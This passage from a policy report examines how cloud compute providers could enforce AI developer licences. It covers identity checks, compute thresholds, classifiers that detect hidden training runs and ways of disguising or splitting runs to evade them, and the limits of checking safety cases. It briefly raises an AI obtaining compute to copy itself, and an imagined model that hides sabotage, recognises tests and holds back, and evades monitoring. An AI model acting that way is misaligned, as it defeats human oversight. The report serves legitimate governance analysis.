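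### Why identity comes first

A provider that checks a licence register will refuse an order from a new company set up by an unlicensed developer. A licence belongs to a legal person, and the new company is not on the register. Founders can create a company in a day, which can help them evade sanctions law because it relies on lists of banned parties and the new company's name is not on them. A developer can still defeat the register lookup in other ways if the provider does not know who is behind an account.

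An unlicensed developer can split a run so that no single company reaches the threshold. Three companies with the same hidden owner might each rent 38,000 H100s for 30 days, one after another, with each passing its checkpoint to the next. Each would perform about a third of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues foresee this tactic and recommend that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total, because a very fast cluster is suspicious even if the customer keeps it only briefly.

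A provider that knows the beneficial owners can add the three rentals together. If the companies use three different providers, someone has to compare the customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and they want official guidance on what it allows. If providers reported every large rental to the register, the regulator could make the comparison without any exchange between competitors. This reporting scheme is also a reconstruction, although Egan and Heim recommend similar one-way reporting for other data on compute use.

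An unlicensed developer can also use someone else's licence. It might persuade a licensed company to order the chips and let it use them, in which case the licence lookup would succeed even though the actual user is unlicensed. Resellers lawfully do something similar when they rent a large cluster and sublet parts of it. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate subletting where relevant. A firmer rule, not in their paper, would treat a reseller as a compute provider whenever it sublets enough capacity to need a check, so that its customers are checked too.

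Even when nobody is cheating, it may be unclear whether a parent company's licence covers a subsidiary or a joint venture. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If five investors hold equal shares, none of them reaches 25 per cent, so the provider would have to decide who controls the company. The provider would also end up with a list of people, whereas the licence names a company. The simplest remedy is probably for the licensing office to list every affiliate that a licence covers, so that providers don't have to interpret shareholders' agreements.

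Egan and Heim expected ownership information to become easier to get from January 2024, when a federal rule would require companies registered in the United States to report who controls them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider would now have to ask customers who controls them and check the answers itself. The licensing office is better placed to do this, because a statute could let it demand documents that a cloud company cannot, and it would need to investigate each applicant only once. The provider would then only have to confirm that the person placing the order acts for the licensed company.

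Identity checks could also catch an AI system that tries to obtain computing power for itself, for example to run copies of itself. Egan and Heim raise this possibility and want providers to make sure that a real legal entity is behind every such account.

### The size of order that triggers the check

The threshold is a number of operations, but the customer orders chips for a period of time. To convert one into the other, the provider needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, meaning the share of that peak that it achieves in practice:

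chips needed = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is half its peak rate with less precise 8-bit numbers. At 34 per cent utilisation, it performs about 0.337 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 2.62 × 10^21 over the 7.78 million seconds in 90 days. Performing 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 38,000 chips.

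Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 for the same chip, utilisation and period. Their figure implies a peak of only 0.63 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly two-thirds of the H100's 16-bit rating, and they do not state the speed they used. The earlier comment by Heim and Egan gives at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which also converts to about 38,000 for 90 days at 34 per cent. The lower figure therefore looks right. With a threshold of 60,000 chips, a customer just below it could perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days without triggering a check.

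Newer chips make the number much lower. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, which it began shipping in 2026, at 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the total for Grok 4.

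| Chips needed for a 90-day run at 34% utilisation | 10^26 operations (common threshold) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^27 (roughly GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 38,000 | 191,000 | 382,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 19,000 | 96,000 | 191,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 9,500 | 47,000 | 95,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 2,200 | 11,000 | 22,000 |

The 8-bit figures are best read as minimums, since chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak at lower precision. Even so, a developer might reach the 10^26 threshold with about 30 racks of 72 Rubin chips each. The racks would need about 5.5 megawatts, based on Nvidia's figure of 40,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site. A rule that set the trigger at 38,000 chips, based on the H100, would let a customer with that many Rubin chips perform up to 1.8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

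A trigger based on computing speed would age better, because the speed needed is the same whatever the chip. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation takes a cluster with a peak of about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second. Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and S. 5616 all placed duties on the operators of clusters or data centres at a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, more than two and a half times as fast. A cluster just under that threshold would have been exempt, although a customer could have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations on it in 90 days. The rule would also have to specify the number format, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and account for rental time, since a customer can perform the same number of operations by renting half as many chips for twice as long.

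For the biggest developers, any of these triggers would apply to almost every major contract. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. The 38,000 chips in the calculation are about 2 per cent of that. At the same utilisation, all 1.7 million could do 10^26 operations in two days. A cap on total operations would therefore do little to limit OpenAI's training, because ordinary work such as answering users' questions would reach it almost at once. The provider could still check OpenAI's licence, but it could enforce a permit for a particular training run only if it could tell training from other work.

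Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so no single provider sees its total use. One solution, also a reconstruction, would be for the register to keep a balance of the compute remaining under each permit. Each provider would reserve part of that balance before granting access and return whatever the developer did not use.

The 10^26 threshold may also be too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. A commenter notes that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. A permit requirement at that threshold would have missed those models, but a licence check would still have applied to Anthropic because it rents such large clusters. A newcomer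 that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations would be harder to catch, since it could rent 19,000 H100s for 90 days without triggering a check.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these developers but require more checks. Even with the threshold at 10^26, Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Banks check far more customers than that, so there seems to be room to lower the threshold somewhat before the checks become a burden.

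### Responses short of refusal

An outright refusal does the least damage before a training run starts, because the developer has no half-trained model to lose and the provider loses only a sale. It is the obvious response to a developer with no licence, although the developer may try another provider. Egan and Heim want providers to keep records of refusals as well as approvals, and investigators could use these records to trace such attempts.

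A cap suits a developer that has a licence but is still waiting for a permit. The provider could let the start-up have 19,000 of its 40,000 chips for the 90 days, enough for about half of 10^26 operations. The start-up could run experiments and train smaller models in the meantime, but it could also begin the large run, save a checkpoint and finish elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues also suggest slowing a customer's access until its approvals arrive, which they compare to a bank temporarily flagging a payment for review. Halving the number of chips would stretch a 90-day run to about 180 days. This gives the regulator more time to decide, but the customer can still finish the run later unless the provider also caps its total compute. Slowing access makes sense for a minor discrepancy in the paperwork, but much less sense if the provider already knows that the customer has no permission.

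Suspension pending review stops all work while the regulator investigates, which is expensive. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, 40,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The law would have to specify who pays, and a deadline for the review would limit the cost. Heim and colleagues mention a narrower option, turning off only the job that caused concern, but the provider would have to know which job that is.

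These responses work best when they are proportionate to the fault. A developer that has missed a renewal date by a week should probably get a warning and a reduced allocation before a suspension, while one whose licence the regulator has revoked should lose access at once. Egan and Heim would let the government direct a provider to pause or end service to any customer that violated the scheme. If providers chose the response themselves, they could treat customers with the same fault differently, and might well be most lenient with a large customer. A refused developer would also need a way to get mistakes corrected, and Heim and colleagues call for an appeals process.

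### What must exist before a provider can refuse anyone

Heim and colleagues list three things that are still missing. The first is a set of formal rules on when developers may have access to compute at a given scale. These rules would have to set the threshold, say how to treat affiliates and resellers, and specify what happens to a customer whose permit expires during a training run. They should also say what a provider does when the register is down. The sensible default is to make new customers wait, since a few hours matter little to a 90-day rental, and to keep serving existing customers. Otherwise, a computer fault in a government office could stop every large training run in the country.

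Providers and the regulator also need a formal way to communicate. The FRONTIER Act's public list would show which large developers had filed their statements, but a permit scheme needs more than names. The provider would need current figures for permitted amounts, prompt notice of revocations, and a contact at the regulator with the authority to resolve mismatches. It would also need a way to confirm that messages came from the regulator, since a developer could sabotage a competitor by forging a revocation. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to run their identification scheme, and that unit could sensibly keep the register too.

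The law would also have to divide authority clearly between government and industry. The regulator could be responsible for keeping the register accurate, and the provider for identifying the customer and acting on the register entry, though neither paper specifies this division. A provider that did both correctly would be protected if a refused customer sued, but would face a penalty if it carelessly admitted an unlicensed developer. Egan and Heim want penalties for deliberate violations to be large enough to deter them. Heim and colleagues also propose spot checks on providers and perhaps licences for the providers themselves.

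This division fails when a developer is its own compute provider, as Google and Meta are. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. The regulator would then do most of the enforcement itself.

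## Can a provider detect unlicensed training on its own machines?

A customer can pass the admission check and then use the chips for something other than what it declared. Suppose a company rents 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days and tells the provider it will use them only for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, but then trains a new frontier model without a permit. The provider has promised not to inspect the customer's code or data, so it has to work out by other means what kind of job the machines are running and how much computation the job has used.

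### What the provider sees

Heim and colleagues sorted the available information by who already collects it and how easily a customer could distort it.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to show | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
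| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are working together, and in what rhythm | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | How much computation took place, and of what kind | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings of the run | No | What the customer is training, and how | Not applicable |

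Six commercial providers said in interviews that they already often use such readings to understand customers' jobs and tune their services. A monitoring duty would therefore mostly require providers to use existing data for a new purpose.

The last row of the table shows the important gap. A provider cannot tell, for example, whether a run started from random weights or from a checkpoint made elsewhere. Attestation might eventually let customers prove such facts without disclosing other details of the run. A law that instead ordered providers to inspect customers' workloads could run into constitutional limits.

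### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means assigning a computing job to a category, such as training, inference or work unrelated to AI. A provider can distinguish training from inference because training includes additional steps. In inference, the chips pass text forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. On a large cluster, the chips go through these steps together and pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in unison. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. A frontier training run also keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks while exchanging little data with the internet.

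Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use these differences:

1. The provider lists the clusters it offers that could train a frontier model at a realistic cost and speed. It can ignore jobs on anything smaller.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on those clusters and records their power use, network traffic and chip activity.
3. It uses the recordings to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that estimates which category a new job belongs to.
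4. When a customer uses one of the listed clusters, the provider asks for a declaration of the work, compares it with the classifier's result, and follows up if the two conflict or the result is uncertain.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a cruder rule that needs no recordings. Providers would check three quantities against fixed thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. They would classify a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer cannot evade this rule by disguising a training run, because adding decoy activity does not reduce the computation that the run needs.

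That is true, but an honest company running a popular model on 50,000 well-connected chips would exceed all three thresholds too. Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because so few companies can afford frontier training that a regulator could inspect them all. Their rule is a good way to decide whom to inspect, but it would not distinguish the dishonest customer in the example from an honest one.

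### Counting the computation

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's work has used. The simplest estimate, which needs only billing data, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. At full speed for all 60 days, the 50,000 H100s in the example would perform 2.6 × 10^26 16-bit operations. At an assumed utilisation of 34 per cent, they would perform 8.7 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26.

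A provider with access to readings from the machines can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the flow of data to and from memory gives a second estimate. If these showed a utilisation of 45 per cent, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. But that total covers everything the customer ran. If the classifier attributed 60 per cent of it to training, the training would come to 6.9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. A classification error therefore makes the training count wrong, and can change the finding on whether the customer needed a permit.

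Electricity use is a poor substitute for these readings because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the customer may control. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in the declared format. With the strictest additional checks, such as re-running the declared work, the uncertainty fell to about 6 per cent of the machine's capacity. A compute provider is better placed than that inspector because it also knows which chips the customer rented and for how long.

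### How well classification works

Early evidence came from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data on 3,430 labelled jobs covering ten families of neural network. The task was to identify the network from about a minute of readings, such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. Their best method, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), was right 93 per cent of the time. Several of the same researchers reached 95 per cent in another paper that year, a figure that Heim and colleagues cite as a sign that workload classification can work.

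The researchers also explain why the result may not carry over to frontier clusters. They ran most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and tested only a few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A further problem is that all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The classifiers learned to tell one kind of network from another, so their accuracy is little evidence that a provider could tell training from inference.

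Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine standard readings once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, missing 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. On a chip model it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised jobs, which partly answers the worry that detection may fail on unfamiliar hardware. Whether the method works at scale remains an open question, because their largest machines had eight chips and all the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, which a 38,000-chip cluster uses in 11 seconds.

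The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguises for training and retrained the classifier after each round. Against disguises it had not learned from, the classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average, provided the designer of the disguise could not study it. When the designer could, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Retraining on a known disguise restored detection to 100 per cent. A provider would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often. However, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, and frontier training always uses many chips.

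Disguising a training run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and used its readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tested four disguises, each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, where an extra test raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. If the same held for a large cluster, a 90-day run would take between four and ten months, and the developer would pay rent for the whole period.

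For a customer that has declared a single purpose, a provider could also learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything that differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a provider that watched 40,000 chips separately would get about 4,500 false alarms an hour, so it would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. Omitting a permitted task causes constant alarms, which the provider would notice, but including training can make the check miss later training without any warning. Commercial customers often change their models and software, so the provider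 would need to update the recordings frequently.

The evidence at the scale of a whole data centre comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training in simulated readings from a site's power meter. The method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 samples. With a day's samples combined, the method caught 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested, with false alarms at about one in a thousand innocent sites. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model.

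A power meter of this kind would matter most for Google and Meta, because a regulator checking these companies' own AI teams cannot rely on readings that the companies could alter. When a provider rents machines to a customer, it can trust the readings because it controls the machines.

### Fifty false alarms for every ten real ones

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because unlicensed frontier training is presumably rare. Suppose that providers screen 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared to be something other than frontier training, and that 10 of them are unlicensed training runs. If the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both kinds of job, it flags 9 or 10 of the unlicensed runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. With one unlicensed run instead of ten, the figure would be about one in fifty.

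| Error rates, if they held for whole jobs | False alarms (of 990) | Unlicensed runs caught (of 10) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both directions | 50 | 9 or 10 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 3.06% false alarms, 1.1% missed | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Day-long power simulation, strongest disguise: 0.1% false alarms, 13% missed | 1 | 9 | 90% |

An automatic cut-off would be a bad policy at any of the error rates in the first two rows. If each of the 50 honest jobs used 40,000 chips at $5 per chip-hour, stopping them would waste $240 million of computing power a day, and any public services running on those chips would go offline. The cut-offs would also hurt the provider, giving it a strong reason to make its classifier less sensitive until the alarms stopped. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider would probably choose a setting that spares legitimate customers, whereas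 a regulator would accept more false alarms to catch more training. A law that relies on classification should therefore specify the setting or let the regulator choose it.

The provider could take the far less burdensome step of asking a flagged customer to explain the job and show, for example, that its chips were answering requests from real users. Sixty such inquiries are manageable, particularly since the customers are large companies with technical staff. A second classifier would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three if its errors were independent of the first one's, but an unusual legitimate job could easily trigger both. For example, bulk inference, in which a company runs a model over a large set of stored questions, can have a regular rhythm much like that of training. The second check therefore needs a different kind of evidence, which the customer usually has.

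If the answer is unconvincing, the provider can report the case to the regulator. The regulator can demand records that the provider cannot, and can order a halt if it confirms the violation. There is usually time for this, since a week of questions takes up less than a tenth of a 90-day run. The exception is the very largest developers, which can perform 10^26 operations in a few days.

### Splitting a run

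A developer can also divide a run so that no provider sees enough of it to become suspicious. This is called structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. (A developer whose whole run stays below the threshold has no need to.)

If a developer moves its checkpoint from one provider to the next, each provider's total stays below the threshold, but a provider can still detect the run from its rate of computing. A cluster of 38,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in 90 days, and the rate is the same even if the customer rents the cluster for only one month. A provider that checks the rate as well as the total can therefore question the customer during the first rental, without knowing about the others.

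Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that a developer staying under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would no longer be at the frontier. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 3,100 H100s, a twelfth of the 38,000 needed for a 90-day run. Many more honest customers rent 3,100 chips than 38,000, so a limit low enough to catch split runs will also produce more false alarms.

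The rate is less useful when a developer uses several providers at once. The developer trains a copy of the model on each cluster, using part of the data, and regularly merges the copies. Each provider then sees only a fraction of the total and the rate. Seferis and Fist propose that providers add together a customer's simultaneous jobs if the jobs exchange more than a set amount of data, and flag the customer for inspection if the sum is too large. This requires providers to know who is behind each account and to send reports on large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for spotting one company that poses as several of its customers, but a provider cannot do that for accounts held elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also concludes that such runs will be hard to detect unless providers share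 information.

Seferis and Fist were fairly confident that data traffic would reveal a split run. Newer training methods can reduce the traffic between clusters by a factor of about 500, but they argued that a frontier run would still exchange a noticeable amount at regular intervals, whereas a normal training job sends almost nothing outside its cluster. That argument has since weakened. Kryś and colleagues point out that traffic between sites can be innocent, since OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centres for ordinary business reasons. The low-traffic experiments that Seferis and Fist discussed also involved models of at most a billion parameters (weights). Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many sites had produced a model with 72 billion parameters by 2026. Shared reports of who rents what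 are a more reliable basis for detection than traffic patterns, because they do not depend on how the developer trains.

### When training looks like use

All of these methods assume that training and inference are separate activities, but developers increasingly mix them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing time and often runs on different machines from those that update the weights. A classifier that assessed each machine separately might label most of the job as inference, even though all of it serves to train the model.

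A provider that counted only weight updates could badly underestimate the computation used in reinforcement learning. If 80 per cent of the computation in a 2 × 10^26-operation job went into producing the model's attempts, the provider would record 4 × 10^25, well below the threshold. A licensing law would have to state whether the attempts count. Including them seems right, since the finished model's abilities come from them, but the provider would then need to know why the customer was running the model, which power and network readings do not show. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp include reinforcement learning in the training jobs they describe, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

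A customer can also gain capability from a large cluster without training anything, because a finished model can give better results when it computes for longer before answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

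A law could avoid the problem by requiring a developer licence from anyone who rents a frontier-scale cluster for AI work, whatever they say they will do with it. The provider could then use billing records and a declaration to identify who needed a licence, without having to tell training from inference. However, companies that only run finished models would need a licence too. The law also would not help enforce training permits, because a licensed developer could still start a run that the regulator had not approved, on a cluster it was entitled to use.

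## How can a provider check safety duties it cannot judge?

A provider might know who its customer is and how much computation it has used, yet be unable to tell whether it is acting safely. A licensing law would probably require more than a licence and a limit on operations. It might require a developer to test its model adequately, protect the weights from theft or make a convincing safety case. If the law also made providers cut off developers that failed in these duties, someone would have to decide which developers had failed.

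### Entries, measurements and judgements

Some duties take a minute to check and others take an expert months, so the competence gap depends on what the law asks for.

| What the checker needs | Examples of duties | How far a provider gets alone |
|---|---|---|
| An entry on a register | Hold a valid licence; file a safety report | All the way, in minutes |
| A measurement | Keep a run below a limit on operations; keep a cluster off the internet; encrypt stored weights | Most of the way, with some error |
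| An expert judgement | Test the model adequately; make a sound safety case; keep the risk of catastrophe low | Hardly past confirming that the documents exist |

Drafters can move a duty from one row to another by changing a few words. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a provider could confirm publication with a web search. Checking that the developer follows its framework requires some measurement, and deciding whether the framework is good requires judgement. A law that let providers serve only developers "with an adequate framework" would require providers to do all three.

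A provider can also check some security duties but not others. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider usually guards the building, updates the machines' built-in software and runs the firewalls, while the customer decides which employees may open which files and trains them in good security habits. A provider can vouch for its own share, and for a little of the customer's if the customer uses its encrypted storage, but it can't know whether the customer's engineers share a password. Heim and colleagues also think that these measures, with a decent effort by the customer, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded experts who keep trying. A provider could therefore check whether a developer encrypts its model weights, but to check whether they are safe from a foreign intelligence service, it would have to judge how capable that service is.

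The law may also regulate individual models, while providers cut off access by account. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a regulator banned one of a customer's models and allowed another, the provider would not know which of the two was running.

### An imagined safety case

Suppose a start-up has trained a model called Heron on chips rented from a compute provider. It now wants to run Heron on the same cluster so that 300 of its engineers can use it to write code. The law forbids the provider from hosting this work unless the start-up has a sound safety case.

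A safety case starts from one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a real example. Its section on misalignment (a model having aims its developer did not intend) is based on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do things without anyone noticing.

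The start-up claims that the chance of Heron causing a catastrophe is about one in 1,000. It argues that Heron would have to be misaligned, be capable of hiding harmful actions, and get past the software that monitors its work. The start-up puts the chance of each at one in ten and multiplies the three together.

| Statement in the safety case | What the provider could check | Where it would have to guess |
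|---|---|---|
| The start-up filed this case on 3 March | The date on the register | Nowhere |
| Training took 1.8 × 10^26 operations | Chip-hours and the chips' counters | How much of the total was training |
| Heron's cluster has no internet connection | Firewall settings and outgoing traffic | Whether employees carry its output elsewhere |
| Heron failed all 60 tests of its ability to hide sabotage | That some job ran on those days | Which tests ran, on which model, and how many results the start-up left out |
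| Heron would have passed if it had the ability | Nothing | Whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether Heron recognised the tests and held back |
| The monitoring software catches nine in ten attempts at sabotage | Perhaps that the software is on | Whether Heron's attempts would resemble the ones the start-up tested |
| The case covers every likely route to catastrophe | Nothing | What nobody has thought of |

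Most of the argument depends on the last three statements, and the provider has almost no evidence for judging them. They are hard for the developer to judge too. In its own report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The last statement corresponds to the report's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

A provider that accepted all the evidence would still have to judge the start-up's risk calculation. Three one-in-ten chances of failure combine to one in 1,000 only if the failures are independent. A model that can hide sabotage from testers may be able to hide it from monitoring software too. If every model with the first ability also had the second, monitoring would add no protection, and the risk would be one in 100, ten times what the start-up claimed. The provider cannot tell from its logs whether the two abilities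 occur together.

Real developers tend to use words in their safety arguments where the start-up used numbers. Anthropic's sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from one kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A provider would have to decide whether "somewhat likely" was good enough to keep hosting the model.

### What the specialists could establish

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures what frontier models can do and reviews companies' claims about their safety. This is its staff's main job, while a compute provider would have to do it on the side. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called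 their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A provider with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

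An assurance based on a model's limited abilities holds only until the next model, and it is becoming harder to give. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

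An earlier review shows that a weak safety case can have a correct conclusion. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) criticised a survey of the model's users for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model was incapable of such research. A provider that enforced a duty to make an adequate safety case would have had grounds to cut off a model that METR considered very low-risk.

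Better access has not removed the uncertainty. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Outside readers can't resolve the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the law required providers to suspend any developer whose model had crossed its early warning threshold, providers would know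 at best that a crossing was plausible.

Cotra (2026) gives a general reason for these difficulties in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' statements on the subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, instead of certifying what companies already claim. If this is right, providers could not close the whole competence gap by hiring, because part of it comes from the lack of scientific methods.

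### Leaving the judgement to the regulator

The regulator could review the safety case and record its decision, so that the provider only has to read the result. The regulator, rather than the provider, would then have to judge Heron well. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The government has classified intelligence and weapons experts, but Khan points out that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent, and that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the named risks.

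OpenAI's framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI did not finish its review in time, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had enough staff. A register for providers would also need a rule for late decisions. If providers treated a pending decision as a yes, an overworked regulator would approve models by default, but treating it as a no would stop developers that had done nothing wrong. Providers could instead do what they would when the register is down, holding new runs and letting existing ones continue, but with a cap on the existing runs.

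The model on the register also has to match the one on the provider's machines. If the regulator approves Heron in March and the start-up trains it further in April, the provider sees the same account and busy cluster, and cannot tell that the approved model has changed. The law could require a new approval whenever a model changes, but developers adjust their models constantly, so it would have to define how large a change counts.

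### Licensed private auditors

Under the June House draft, private auditors licensed by CAISI would examine frontier developers with revenues above $500 million for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner. Developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found and would face a civil penalty of $1 million for each violation. To involve compute providers, Congress would have to add a certificate that providers could look up and require them to refuse developers without one.

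Private firms can hire faster and pay more than a government office. But the standard they audit against may be one the developer wrote. Khan complains that the annual audits in OpenAI's framework would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A company could then pass easily by promising little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, accused it of writing a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor who checked only that framework would have no basis for objecting to how a company's engineers used a model like Heron.

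Auditors' independence is also a problem. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that displeased one could lose a fifth of its market. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR is understaffed and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

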